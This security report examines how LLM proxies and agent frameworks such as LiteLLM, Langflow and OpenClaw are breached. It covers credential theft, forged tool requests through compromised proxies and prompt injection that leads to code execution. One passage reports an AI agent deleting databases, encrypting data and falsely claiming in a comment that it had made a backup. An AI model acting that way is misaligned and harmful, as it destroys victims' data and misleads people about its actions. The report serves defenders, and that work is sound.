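VulnCheck deliberately leaves real Langflow servers vulnerable as honeypots. Reiter and colleagues count more than 15,000 successful attempts on them through CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769. The last of these flaws makes Langflow evaluate an attacker's text as code. The count is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one automated scanner can make thousands of attempts. VulnCheck separately found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers online.

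Two of the intrusions lasted for weeks. In the first, the attacker installed a credential collector and a remote-access tool, and added an hourly task to maintain access. The collector ran for about 20 seconds on May 30 and sent what it found to an outside server.

The second attacker got in on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow had fixed more than a year earlier. A cryptocurrency miner started running on May 29. On June 10 the attacker turned off the machine's audit log, so investigators have less evidence of what happened afterward. Two weeks later the attacker was using the server to scan for other targets.

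Sysdig saw attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours. The same harmless test command came from four of them, probably sent by one operator looking for servers on which the exploit worked. An attacker using the fifth address copied all the environment variables, searched for database and settings files, and read the settings files. An attacker using the sixth tried to install a second program. Results from the fifth and sixth addresses went to the same control server, so one operator may have used both.

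Attackers using CVE-2026-0768 wanted much the same things. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* lists keys for Langflow, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud, Langflow's own secret key, SSH access and command history. SecurityWeek reports that VulnCheck counted more than 360 of these attempts on its honeypots in Britain within days. For all these flaws, there is much better public evidence of what attackers look for than of what they have taken from working systems.

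### The late-2026 fixes and the sandbox

For more than a year, Langflow's developers repaired flaws one endpoint at a time. According to Langflow's *release notes* (2026), version 1.13, dated October 22, 2026, turned auto-login off by default in official packages. The earlier default, with auto-login on, had made many of the flaws easy to reach.

Version 1.13.2 went further and let only administrators write component code, unless the operator chooses otherwise. This restriction also applies to existing installations when they upgrade, according to Langflow's *Block custom components*. The validation endpoint now applies the restriction before it parses the submitted code. When a visitor runs a public flow, the server uses its own copy of each component's code and refuses any component it does not recognize. An operator can also turn off custom code for everyone, though that setting is still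 in beta and the developers advise against relying on it alone.

These changes deal with the cause more directly than the sandbox does. *Sandbox backends*, in Langflow's version 1.13 documentation, describes an option to run code in a small virtual machine, separate from the Langflow process. If the virtual machine is unavailable, the code fails to run, which is safer than running it without protection or warning.

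But the sandbox is off by default, and it covers only the Python Interpreter component and a similar older tool. The code that defines custom components runs in the server's own process before Langflow invokes any sandbox, so turning the sandbox on would not have stopped attackers from exploiting any of the five flaws in the table.

It does address a real weakness in the Python Interpreter, whose earlier restrictions failed. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes a list of permitted modules that left all of Python's built-in functions available. LiteLLM's developers made the same mistake with guardrails.

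### Break-ins that start with a file

Some RCE flaws in agent frameworks are in features that aren't meant to run code, such as file upload. In CVE-2026-5027, Langflow used the file name supplied with an upload without removing the parts that refer to other folders, so an attacker could write a file anywhere the server had permission to. An attacker who can write files in the right places can usually get the machine to run one of them. The Stack reports that Langflow 1.9.0 fixed the flaw.

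n8n, a workflow tool that many people use to build agents, had the opposite problem in CVE-2026-21858, which became public in January 2026. Its web forms could accept uploaded files, but the code that handled them did not check that a request really contained an upload. An outsider could describe a file already on the server, and n8n would treat that file as the upload. If the workflow returned the file's contents, the outsider could read n8n's database and encryption key, forge an administrator's login and create a workflow that ran commands. The security company Cyera demonstrated this chain, and version 1.121.0 closed it.

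The administrator's details are in the database and the encryption key is in a separate settings file, so an attacker needs both files to forge the login. A blast-radius graph would need a node for having both files, with an arrow to the administrator's account and another from that account to the whole machine.

### Model servers and unsafe deserialization

Model servers have less reason to run users' code, but some have run it by accident while receiving data. To send an object, a program first turns it into bytes (*serialization*). The receiving program then turns the bytes back into an object (*deserialization*).

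The danger depends on the format. JSON can describe only simple data, such as text, numbers and lists, but Python's pickle format can describe almost any object, because a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include calling a function with particular values, so whoever writes the pickle chooses what the receiver runs. The code runs during loading, before the program can inspect the result. Python's documentation warns developers never to load a pickle from a source they don't trust.

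Model servers use pickle because a large model may run on several machines that constantly exchange Python objects. Pickle is convenient for this, and reasonably safe if only those machines can connect. In vLLM, a popular open-source model server, one of these connections was open on every network the machine belonged to (CVE-2025-32444). Anyone who could reach it could send a pickle and run their own code on the machine. The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.6.5 until 0.8.5, but only for operators who used Mooncake, an add-on that moves a model's intermediate results between machines.

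In November 2025 the security company Oligo described the same unsafe pattern in several products, including vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and SGLang. The flaw spread when developers copied code from one project to another. These were researchers' findings rather than observed attacks.

In August 2025 Wiz showed that an error message from Nvidia's Triton server revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton let callers register shared memory by name without checking whether the name belonged to a private area. An attacker could therefore use the leaked name to read and change Triton's own data, and from there gain RCE.

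The best-documented attacks in this group targeted Ray, which companies use to spread computing work across many machines and to serve models. They needed neither trick, because Ray had an endpoint that accepted programs to run and required no login (CVE-2023-48022). Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it expected operators to keep Ray on a private network. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray systems since September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, which used compromised Ray systems to attack others.

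### Agents that run with all of a user's privileges

Langflow and Ray usually run on servers, which a company can isolate from its other systems. OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer with all of the user's privileges, so a fault in any part of it matters.

Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, nearly six a day. They kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable source code in a language their tools could read. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest group, with 77 advisories, covered flaws that let someone bypass an authorization check. Flaws in another 31 let someone reach files outside the intended folder, and flaws in 30 let someone insert commands.

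The researchers then used the 229 advisories published before April to write rules for two programs that search source code for likely flaws. They tested the rules on the 217 advisories published later.

| Code-search program | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the agent-specific rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, but the test was generous. A program got credit for any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning was about something else. On OpenClaw's current code, the two programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample (12%) matched the problem the rule described.

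The advisories come from one project and are not evidence of attacks. Most describe flaws that do not by themselves allow remote code execution. The researchers inferred from the agent's design that nothing inside it would contain a fault, but they did not test this by breaking into each part. Still, the design explains why a small mistake can be serious. For example, if the code that loads an add-on runs the add-on's setup program before checking permission, that program already has access to the user's files and saved passwords by the time of the check.

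### When prompt injection leads to RCE

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows them. This can make the agent misuse its tools, but it does not in itself run the attacker's code. In the earlier refund example, a dishonest complaint might lead the model to request a refund for a parcel that did arrive, but it could not extract the database password, which the model never receives. RCE does not depend on the model, and attackers can exploit all five Langflow flaws in the table without one.

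Prompt injection leads to remote code execution (RCE) when the model's output reaches something that executes it. The simplest case is an agent with a tool for running commands or code. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, because the tool is working as its developers intended. Some Langflow components ask a model to write code in response to a user's input and then run the code. If the code runs in a sandbox, the attacker also needs a way to escape it.

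The Python Interpreter's developers restricted the built-in functions, but the restrictions could be bypassed. According to IBM's *Python Interpreter Sandbox Bypass Leading to Sensitive Data Exposure*, anyone who could send input to a deployed flow or agent that used the component could get past them and read the server's provider keys and database credentials.

An agent without a tool for running code can still be vulnerable if the framework mishandles the model's reply. Suppose a tool meant only to open files inserts the file name the model chooses into a system command. Hidden instructions could then make the model choose a name that the system runs as a second command.

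Deserialization can also give attackers a way to run code. LangChain, a library for building agents, saves its own objects as JSON with a special label. Until December 2025, it did not properly distinguish that label from the same text in ordinary data (CVE-2025-68664). A model's reply containing the label could therefore become a LangChain object when a program saved and reloaded it. This could expose secrets in environment variables and, in some setups, might run code.

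Training a model to refuse malicious instructions helps only with attacks that go through the model. Zhang and colleagues point to OpenClaw flaws in which the attacker controlled a value that the agent wrote to a log or an error message, so the model had no chance to refuse. It makes sense to treat remote code execution and prompt injection as separate starting points in a blast-radius graph. But if an agent can run commands outside a sandbox, prompt injection can have the same result as remote code execution, because anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to run commands on the machine.

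## How does code execution lead to databases and cloud accounts?

An attacker who can run code on a proxy or an agent framework usually looks for credentials first, because they give access to other systems. Microsoft's August 2026 report is the most detailed public account of what happens next. It covers the LiteLLM break-in mentioned earlier, as well as break-ins on RAGFlow, which lets people ask a model questions about their documents, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The attackers looked for secrets on all three systems but found them in different places, so a defense that worked on one might have failed on another.

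### From a LiteLLM proxy to its database

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers likely got in by exploiting the proxy's exposed interface, but it does not attribute the intrusion to a particular flaw.

The attackers' commands ran with the LiteLLM process's privileges. Linux exposes each process's environment variables in a file that other programs running under the same account can normally read. The attackers' program searched this file for anything that looked like a secret, such as provider keys, the master key and passwords, and for the database connection string, which includes the password. It then sent the results to an outside server, and had three ways of doing so in case one was missing or blocked.

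Another program used the connection string to log in to the proxy's PostgreSQL database, which ran as a separate service on Azure. The program copied the model-configuration and virtual-key records, which Microsoft says could include provider keys and the virtual keys themselves. The attackers had the correct password and were logging in from a machine that regularly connected to the database, so they did not need to exploit a database flaw.

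The attackers also installed a cryptocurrency miner, deleted other miners' scheduled tasks and gave one of their programs the name of the Python interpreter. They added their own SSH key to a service account so that they could log in again without exploiting LiteLLM, and they marked some files so that an ordinary delete command would fail. Updating LiteLLM would have fixed the vulnerability they exploited but would not have undone any of these changes.

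The table lists what each step needed and a control that could have stopped it. Microsoft does not say which of these controls the owner had.

| Step | What the attackers needed | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands on the proxy | A vulnerable proxy they could reach | An update, or a private network |
| Read the environment variables | The proxy's own account, or a more powerful one | Keeping long-lived secrets out of the environment |
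| Send the secrets away | A route to an outside server | Egress control that allows only necessary addresses |
| Copy the database records | The connection string, a route to the database and permission to read the records | None that leaves the proxy working normally |
| Install the miner | A download, and a folder from which programs can run | Egress control, or a folder that does not allow programs to run |
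| Tune the processor for mining | High privileges on the host machine | A container without those privileges |
| Log in again later | Permission to add an SSH key, and an SSH service they could reach | A read-only file system, or no SSH access from outside |

The database step is the hardest to block because the attackers read records that the proxy itself must read to check virtual keys and choose models. A firewall that admits only the proxy would stop someone using the stolen password from another machine, but these attackers connected from the proxy. Limiting the permissions of the proxy's database account is still worthwhile if the same server holds other data, because an attacker can read every database on the server if the proxy logs in as its administrator.

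Egress control would have helped at more steps than any other measure except keeping the attackers out. The attackers could still have read the secrets and copied the records, but they would have had trouble getting them off the machine. The rules also have to cover domain name lookups, because some of the attackers' programs sent signals by looking up specially constructed domain names. These lookups can pass through a firewall that checks only web connections.

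Preventing programs from running in temporary folders would have been less effective. It could have stopped the downloaded miner but not the database theft, because the attackers passed the code for the theft directly to Python, which LiteLLM requires.

Microsoft does not report what the attackers did with the keys afterward, so the case is good evidence of how far they could reach but not of how much the theft harmed the owner.

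### Keys stolen as people entered them

The attackers targeted keys that the LiteLLM proxy already held, while on RAGFlow they set up a way to capture keys that people would enter later.

Microsoft first saw the RAGFlow server fetch a web address that the attackers had supplied, possibly to test whether they could make it contact outside machines. Several days later, they were running code on it. Microsoft has high confidence that they likely got in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which vulnerability, if any, let them run code. Several known flaws would fit, but Microsoft could not distinguish between them from its records because all the relevant code runs in the same process.

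The attackers' programs found RAGFlow's installation folder, added a hidden file and changed the start-up code to load that file every time RAGFlow started. The hidden code intercepted the function that saves settings for model providers. When someone entered a provider key, the code sent the attackers a copy, along with the provider's name, the model and the address to use. RAGFlow then saved the settings as usual. If the copy failed to send, the code suppressed the error so that the user would not notice. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency miner on this system, so there was no sudden processor load to reveal the attack.

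Encrypting keys in the database does not protect against this, because the attackers get each key before RAGFlow stores it. On this server, an operator who suspected a leak and entered a new provider key into the application would have given the attackers that key too. The operator has to rebuild the application from a clean copy before entering a new key. A restart is not enough if the altered files survive it.

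### One container that could read the others' secrets

In the Kestra case, the attackers got secrets belonging to other programs on the same machine. In its detailed account, Microsoft has high confidence that they likely got in by exploiting CVE-2026-49869, which lets an outsider bypass Kestra's login. In its summary of the three cases, Microsoft says only that they likely exploited the exposed interface, and mentions the CVE as relevant background.

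Once past the login, the attackers could run code without exploiting a second flaw. Kestra is built to run tasks, so they could create a workflow that ran their commands.

Those commands ran inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. A program in one container normally cannot read another container's environment variables. But Kestra's container had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, the software that manages the containers. Workflow tools often have this access so they can start a new container for each task. The attackers used the socket to request the settings of every running container, including its environment variables. Microsoft says they collected cloud, database and other secrets from those variables.

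If a LiteLLM proxy had been running on the same machine, its master key and database connection string would have been among the results, even if LiteLLM were fully up to date and had no connection to Kestra. A blast-radius graph drawn only from Kestra's own credentials would miss this exposure, so the graph also needs an arrow from Kestra to every container that the same copy of Docker manages.

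Docker generally runs with full control of the host, so an attacker could also use the socket to start a new container with access to all the host's files. Microsoft does not report that these attackers did so. Removing the socket from Kestra's container would have cut off the attackers' access to the other containers, but they could still have mined cryptocurrency and read Kestra's own secrets.

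The attackers later ran a script that collected more data and saved it in Kestra's built-in key-value store, which left fewer files for investigators to find. Saving it there may also have let them retrieve the data through Kestra's ordinary web interface. If so, egress control would not have stopped them, because the data would have left in a reply to an incoming request.

### Why encrypting the stored keys often fails

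LiteLLM encrypts provider keys before saving them in its database, so the records stolen from the proxy may have included keys that were unreadable on their own. Microsoft does not say whether the attackers decrypted any. Decrypting them would have been easy if the attackers had the right secret from the environment variables.

LiteLLM hashes the salt key with SHA-256 to get a 256-bit encryption key. If the operator has not set a salt key, LiteLLM hashes the master key instead. It encrypts the data with a well-regarded method that also detects tampering. According to LiteLLM's *Rotating Master Key*, the same secret protects model settings, provider credentials, MCP server credentials and any environment variables stored in the database.

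The proxy must send the real provider key with each request without waiting for someone to enter a password, so the running program needs a way to decrypt the key. An attacker who can run code with the program's privileges can decrypt it the same way, however strong the cipher is.

The attackers on Microsoft's LiteLLM proxy searched for variables with "master" in their names. On a proxy without a separate salt key, that search would find the secret that decrypts everything the proxy encrypts.

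This table shows whether an attacker could read provider keys that LiteLLM had encrypted in its database. It applies to deployments where the operator supplied the salt key and master key as environment variables.

| Operator's setup | Attacker has only a copy of the database | Attacker has RCE on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Long random salt key | No | Yes |
| No salt key, long random master key | No | Yes |
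| No salt key, example master key from the setup guide | Yes | Yes |

LiteLLM has since made the mistake in the last row harder to make. According to LiteLLM, the proxy now will not start if the master key is missing, blank or a publicly known unsafe value. If there is a database and no salt key, the proxy also counts how many stored values the unsafe key can decrypt, so the operator can see whether changing the master key will require extra work. Changing the master key does not protect a copy of the database that someone has already stolen, so the operator also has to replace the provider keys stored in that copy.

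MLflow, an open-source platform with its own AI gateway, has a design similar to LiteLLM's. It encrypts all the API keys in its database with a single passphrase.

Operators can instead keep the keys in a secret manager, a separate service that gives secrets to authorized programs. But the instructions for Amazon's service in LiteLLM's *Secret Manager* begin by putting an Amazon access key in the proxy's environment. An attacker with RCE can still get the secrets, with the extra step of taking that key and using it to request them. The secret manager does keep provider keys out of the database and its backups, and it lets the owner cut off the proxy's access in one place.

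### Reading the database without running code

Encryption is more useful when an attacker can read the database but can't run code on the proxy, as with CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key check.

Normally a program sends the database a fixed query and supplies the user's text separately, so the database cannot run that text as an instruction. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), one of LiteLLM's queries instead put the caller's key directly in the query text. An attacker could send a false key that ended the quoted text early, and the database would run the rest as part of the query.

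*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes attack attempts that the security company Sysdig recorded on April 26. The attacker went straight for virtual keys, stored provider credentials and the proxy's stored environment variables, and ignored the tables of users and teams. When one table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's exact capitalization. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's database design beforehand or had help from a language model.

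The first attempt came more than five days after LiteLLM published the advisory on its own GitHub page on April 20, and 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which many companies' alerts rely on. The attackers may therefore have been slower than the 36-hour figure suggests.

Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key afterward, so only attempted theft is confirmed. Clark still advises operators to treat any vulnerable proxy that was on the internet as compromised and to replace all its keys. That's sensible, since an operator may have no record of which queries succeeded.

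Clark compares the damage from a successful theft to the compromise of a cloud account, because one stored credential may give access to Amazon's model service and another to a company's OpenAI account. This probably overstates the immediate damage for a proxy with a strong, separate salt key. LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials* confirms that the stored credentials are encrypted, so the attacker would still need the key to decrypt them.

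An attacker may also have a longer way around the encryption. Clark says that the table of virtual keys can include the master key. An attacker who obtained a usable master key could log in as an administrator and run code through one of LiteLLM's administrator features. That code could then read the salt key, so a flaw that at first exposed only encrypted provider keys would end up exposing the keys themselves. A blast-radius graph would show this path as an arrow from the database back to the proxy.

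### Temporary credentials from the cloud

A cloud machine can get some credentials on request, even though they are not stored in a file, a database or an environment variable.

Cloud companies let customers assign a machine a role with a list of permissions, such as reading one storage folder or calling a model. A program on the machine gets temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service, at an address that outsiders cannot reach directly. This is a form of workload identity, and it means developers don't have to put a permanent cloud key on the machine. But the service can generally verify only that a request came from that machine, so it can't distinguish the proxy's code from an attacker's.

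The credentials expire, often within hours, but an attacker who still controls the machine can request new ones. Copied credentials often work elsewhere until they expire, unless the owner has restricted where they can be used.

Wiz showed how to get such credentials from LiteLLM without running code on it. Shriki describes pass-through endpoints, which let an administrator forward certain requests to any web address. LiteLLM does not check whether that address is private, so an administrator can choose the metadata service. The proxy then sends the request from its own machine and returns the response to the caller.

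IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, is meant to make this kind of attack harder. A program must first request a session token and then include it in a header on later requests. This stops many attackers who can make a server contact an address but can't control the headers it sends. According to The Hacker News, Wiz got around this by using a documented LiteLLM feature that forwards headers chosen by the caller, which let it supply the ones IMDSv2 requires.

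The demonstrated attack obtained the cloud credentials of the machine running LiteLLM. What an attacker can do with such credentials depends on the permissions of the machine's cloud role. If the role can only call two models, the attacker can run up charges on those models. If it can read every secret in the account, the attacker could use those secrets to reach databases and other machines. An administrator's role could give the attacker control of the whole account. The hijacked machine that Darktrace described had permission to use Amazon's model service, so its role was useful to an attacker even if it allowed nothing else.

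To use this technique, an attacker must already have administrator access to the proxy, which they can get if the example master key was never changed. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) notes that the MCP login bypass Wiz also found does not give that access, so attackers can't simply combine the two. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using the technique on a real system.

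The LiteLLM project trusts administrators and considers the feature to be working as intended, so there is no fix to install. If the proxy does not need cloud credentials, an operator can block it from reaching the metadata service. If it does need them, for instance to call Amazon's models, the role's permissions determine how much someone who steals them can do.

### Three kinds of credential in one container

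Companies often run model servers on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It groups containers into units called pods, and a pod may need credentials for several purposes at once. Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, list what an attacker might find in a single pod that runs a model on Microsoft's Kubernetes service:

- A service account token, for calling Kubernetes and other programs in the same cluster.
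- Credentials for the systems that build and deliver software, including the stores that hold container images and models.
- A managed identity, Microsoft's form of workload identity, for using the company's Azure resources.

The second kind can let an attacker reach machines that the first pod could never connect to. If the pod can only download models, the attacker can copy them, but if it can also upload them, the attacker could replace a model that other pods will later load. Sharma and Sedai say that most of the production systems they analyzed loaded model files without scanning them, although some model formats can carry code.

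The 86 seconds in the title comes from one breach, which the researchers reconstructed from the Kubernetes service's records. It is the time between a malicious software package arriving in the pod and the managed identity's credentials leaving the cluster, so it excludes the time the attackers spent preparing the package and getting it into the pod, as well as anything they did with the credentials later. The researchers do not say whose system it was, and we can't infer from one case how long such thefts usually take. The case does show that an attacker can have the credentials before a person has time to read an alert.

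Credential theft might not trigger an alert, because programs that run models often install packages while running and have good reasons to request credentials from the metadata service. Sharma and Sedai found that an attacker's request looked the same as a legitimate one. The theft required neither a known vulnerability nor an escape from the container.

An attacker may also not need to escape the container to take over the whole machine. Containers that use GPUs often run with extra privileges, and the researchers say that taking over one frequently means taking over its host machine. That would expose the credentials of every other pod on that machine.

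They also report that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. Deleting an unused identity is one of the few ways to reduce a blast radius without losing functionality, but somebody has to check first that a job that runs once a year doesn't need it.

### The proxy's own database and the databases behind it

Reports that attackers "reached the database" can refer to the proxy or agent framework's own database, which holds its settings, users and keys, or to the company's other databases, which hold business records such as customers' names and orders. An agent program often has a password for one of these business databases, but a proxy that only forwards requests to models doesn't need one.

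In the LiteLLM case Microsoft reported, attackers copied records from the proxy's own database on a working system. Microsoft does not report that they went on to reach a customer database.

A Langflow case went further, but the connection between the two databases is uncertain. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent entered a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, searched its environment for secrets and copied its PostgreSQL database. It then scanned the internal network and got into a file store that still had its default password, where it found another set of credentials. Clark mentions a "jail" and text planted for the attacker to find, which suggests the Langflow server was a decoy.

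The agent's main target was a separate production server with a MySQL database, apparently belonging to a real victim. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also issued commands to delete whole databases, including some with customer data. The encryption key appeared on the screen once, but the agent did not save it or send it anywhere, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the configuration. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

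The attacker broke into Langflow, an agent framework, and also destroyed business data, but there is no proof that access to Langflow made this possible. The agent logged in to MySQL with the main administrator's password, and Clark does not know where that password came from. Sysdig did not see the agent find it in the victim's systems. The MySQL server was also directly on the internet, so anyone with the password could have logged in from anywhere.

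The clearest documented path from code execution through a cloud account to an internal database started in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python in a web browser, rather than in an LLM proxy or agent framework. An attacker exploited a flaw in marimo on May 10, 2026. Sysdig says the attacker, again using an AI agent, took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them to get an SSH key from Amazon's secret manager. With that key, the attacker logged in to a gateway server and copied an entire internal PostgreSQL database through it in less than two minutes.

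Marimo is neither a proxy nor an agent framework, so we can't tell from this case how often attackers follow this path from either one. But only the first step depended on marimo. A LiteLLM proxy with the same two cloud credentials would have given an attacker the same access.

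## What can a compromised proxy do to the agents that rely on it?

An attacker who copies a provider key can use it without returning to the proxy. An attacker who stays on the proxy can also read and change the traffic between agents and their models, because every request and reply passes through it in plain text.

According to Obsidian Security, that traffic tends to contain personal data, internal tickets, source code, customer data and secrets that people have pasted into prompts. A coding agent can also expose secrets that nobody pasted, because it sends the model the files it is working on and the output of commands it has run. A database password in one of those files would go through the proxy too. Even after a company replaces its stolen passwords, the attacker still knows what was in the conversations they read.

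### A forged tool request

Agents act on the tool requests in a model's replies. An attacker who controls the proxy can swap a reply for one that contains a different request. If the forged request names a tool the agent has and uses the right format, the agent usually cannot tell that the model didn't write it.

Obsidian demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a developer's own computer. The researchers used flaws they had found in LiteLLM to take over the proxy that connected Claude Code to its model. The developer typed only "hello", but the agent received a forged tool request and ran the researchers' command, which gave them remote control of the developer's machine. Claude Code was in a mode where an automatic check approves each action instead of the developer, and the check did not prevent the attack.

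*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a compromised proxy can alter a harmless response from the provider before it reaches the agent. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't have to persuade the model to misbehave.

A blast-radius graph needs an arrow from the proxy to every agent that uses it. The damage an attacker can do through each agent depends on its tools. If 200 developers run coding agents through one proxy, an attacker who controls it may be able to run commands on 200 computers, including ones that can't be reached from the internet. A help-desk application that only summarizes emails has no tools, so a forged tool request does nothing to it, but the attacker could still falsify the summaries.

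Updating the proxy may not end the tampering. LiteLLM can load extensions, called callbacks, that run on every request and do not appear on the administrator's web page. Obsidian advises operators to check the callbacks in the settings file and verify that nobody has altered the installed code.

### Changes that pass the tests

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested altering code that an agent was about to write, so that the code still did its job but had a security weakness. Such changes are harder to spot than a command that opens a remote session, which a security team might notice.

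Five models worked on 12 bugs in Django, a popular web framework, and on 100 exercises each from APPS, a set of programming problems. The researchers ran the ordinary tests a developer would see and a security test the developer would not see.

| Task | Replies | Passed ordinary tests | Failed the hidden security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Unaltered | 58.1% | 10.5% |
| Django | Altered | 51.7% | 69.0% |
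| APPS | Unaltered | 65.4% | 0% |
| APPS | Altered | 62.4% | 99.7% of solutions that passed the ordinary tests |

The 69.0% for Django includes fixes that failed the ordinary tests, and a developer would probably have rejected those. At most 51.7% of the altered fixes could have both passed those tests and contained the weakness, which is still a lot. The altered replies barely changed how often the ordinary tests passed.

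With false alarms limited to 5%, the best program for detecting suspicious content flagged only 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the Django fixes. The inserted code was valid and looked plausible, so such programs had little to detect.

### Routers that tamper with replies

The observed cases of tampering involve routers (another name for LLM proxies) run by strangers. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

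Trying out a router first is not a reliable safeguard. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes two of the nine in more detail. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered replies only for agents that ran commands without asking and were working on projects written in Rust or Go.

A request may also pass through several routers, and the user chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, and other people's traffic began to flow through them. This traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 401 of which would run commands without asking the user. A criminal running the same routers could have attacked these sessions, though the researchers did not.

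None of this shows what attackers do after breaking into a company's own proxy. Neither Microsoft nor Darktrace reported altered replies in the LiteLLM proxy break-ins described earlier. That is only weak evidence that attackers didn't alter any, because someone would generally have to compare a reply with the provider's original to notice a subtle change.

### Using a tool without its password

Attackers can also reach an agent's resources through the MCP servers connected to the proxy. If they can call those servers' tools, they don't need to deceive an agent. Shriki notes that the MCP login bypass in LiteLLM could let an attacker use a GitHub tool to read code repositories and create issues, which are entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks.

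Suppose a proxy is connected to two MCP servers, each on its own machine. The permissions here are invented.

| | Database tool | Code-repository tool |
|---|---|---|
| Credential on the MCP server | Password for an account that can read the orders table | Token that can read 30 repositories and create issues |
| What the attacker can do | Read every order | Copy the code in all 30 repositories and post issues |
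| What the attacker still can't do | Change an order, or log in to the database directly | Change the code, or use the token elsewhere |

The attacker gets the tools' permissions without seeing the password or the token. Changing the password, the usual response to a break-in, is ineffective because the operator would give the new one to the MCP server, which would go on answering the attacker's requests. The operator has to cut off the attacker's access to the server instead. The database's log may not help much either, since it would show queries from the usual account.

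The attacker may gain more if the credentials are on the proxy's machine, which can happen when the proxy stores access tokens or runs the MCP server as a local program. With RCE on the proxy, the attacker can take the token and use it directly. If the token also permits deleting repositories, the attacker can delete them even though the tool offers no such function.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also contained the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did,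 so it overwrote the billing records.

An MCP server with its own database password is in much the same position as the compiler. The caller chooses the request, and the database checks only whether the server's account is allowed to make it. The coding agent in Obsidian's demonstration was a confused deputy too, because it used the developer's permissions to run someone else's command.

One remedy is to send the caller's own permission with the request. The compiler would then have needed the user's permission to write to the billing file, which the user didn't have. LiteLLM's support for outside access tokens works this way. It passes the caller's GitHub token to GitHub, which decides what that caller may do. GitHub should reject a made-up token even if the proxy lets it through, but there is no such second check when an MCP server uses its own stored password.

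This remedy is weaker against an attacker with RCE on the proxy, who could copy users' tokens as they arrive. But the attacker would get only the access of people who used the proxy during the break-in, not the full access of a shared account.

### Redirecting an up-to-date proxy

An attacker can also change where the proxy sends requests. In August 2026 LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-84377, which let any user with a valid key make the proxy send a model request, along with its provider key, to an address the user chose. LiteLLM had a list of settings that users were not allowed to change, but the list was incomplete and the check did not look at nested settings.

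Crosley found that every final release before August 9 was affected and that versions 1.97.0 and later are not. An operator who had updated only to 1.84.0, which fixed the MCP login bypass, therefore needed to update again.

Updating the proxy does not stop someone who has a valid administrator key. An administrator can use the pass-through endpoints described earlier to make even a fully updated LiteLLM proxy forward requests to any address. Wiz included these endpoints in the LiteLLM research it presented at the DEF CON security conference in August.

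Administrators also set the address for each model, which lets a company connect the proxy to its own model server. An attacker with an administrator key could point a model's name at a server they control. Every agent that asked for that model would then get the attacker's replies, and the attacker wouldn't need to run any code on the proxy. By contrast, CVE-2026-84377 redirects the caller's own request and exposes the provider key, but doesn't change other users' replies.

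This use of an administrator key is possible but has not been reported, though attackers have tried to get the access it requires. Zenity Labs' honeypots received requests to create new administrator accounts. An account that an attacker created before an update could still work afterward, so operators need to check the list of administrators as well as the version number.

### Why encrypted connections don't help

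Agents normally connect to a proxy over TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proxy ends the agent's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. Both connections can be secure, but the proxy still has the unencrypted text. The agent can use TLS to verify that it has reached the right proxy, but not to check whether the proxy has changed the model's reply.

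Encrypting everything between the agent and the provider would prevent the proxy from reading the traffic, but it would also hide the name of the requested model. The proxy needs that name to choose a provider, and choosing a provider is one of the main reasons to have a proxy.

A filter on the developer's computer offers some protection. Liu and colleagues tested one that blocked commands that downloaded from unlisted sites or installed unlisted packages. According to Crosley, it stopped every altered command in the basic test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. Every attack that the researchers designed with the filter in mind got through.

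### Signed responses

The provider could instead sign each response using a secret that only the provider has, much as mail servers sign email so that recipients can detect changes. The proxy could read a signed response, but it could not alter the signed part without making the signature invalid.

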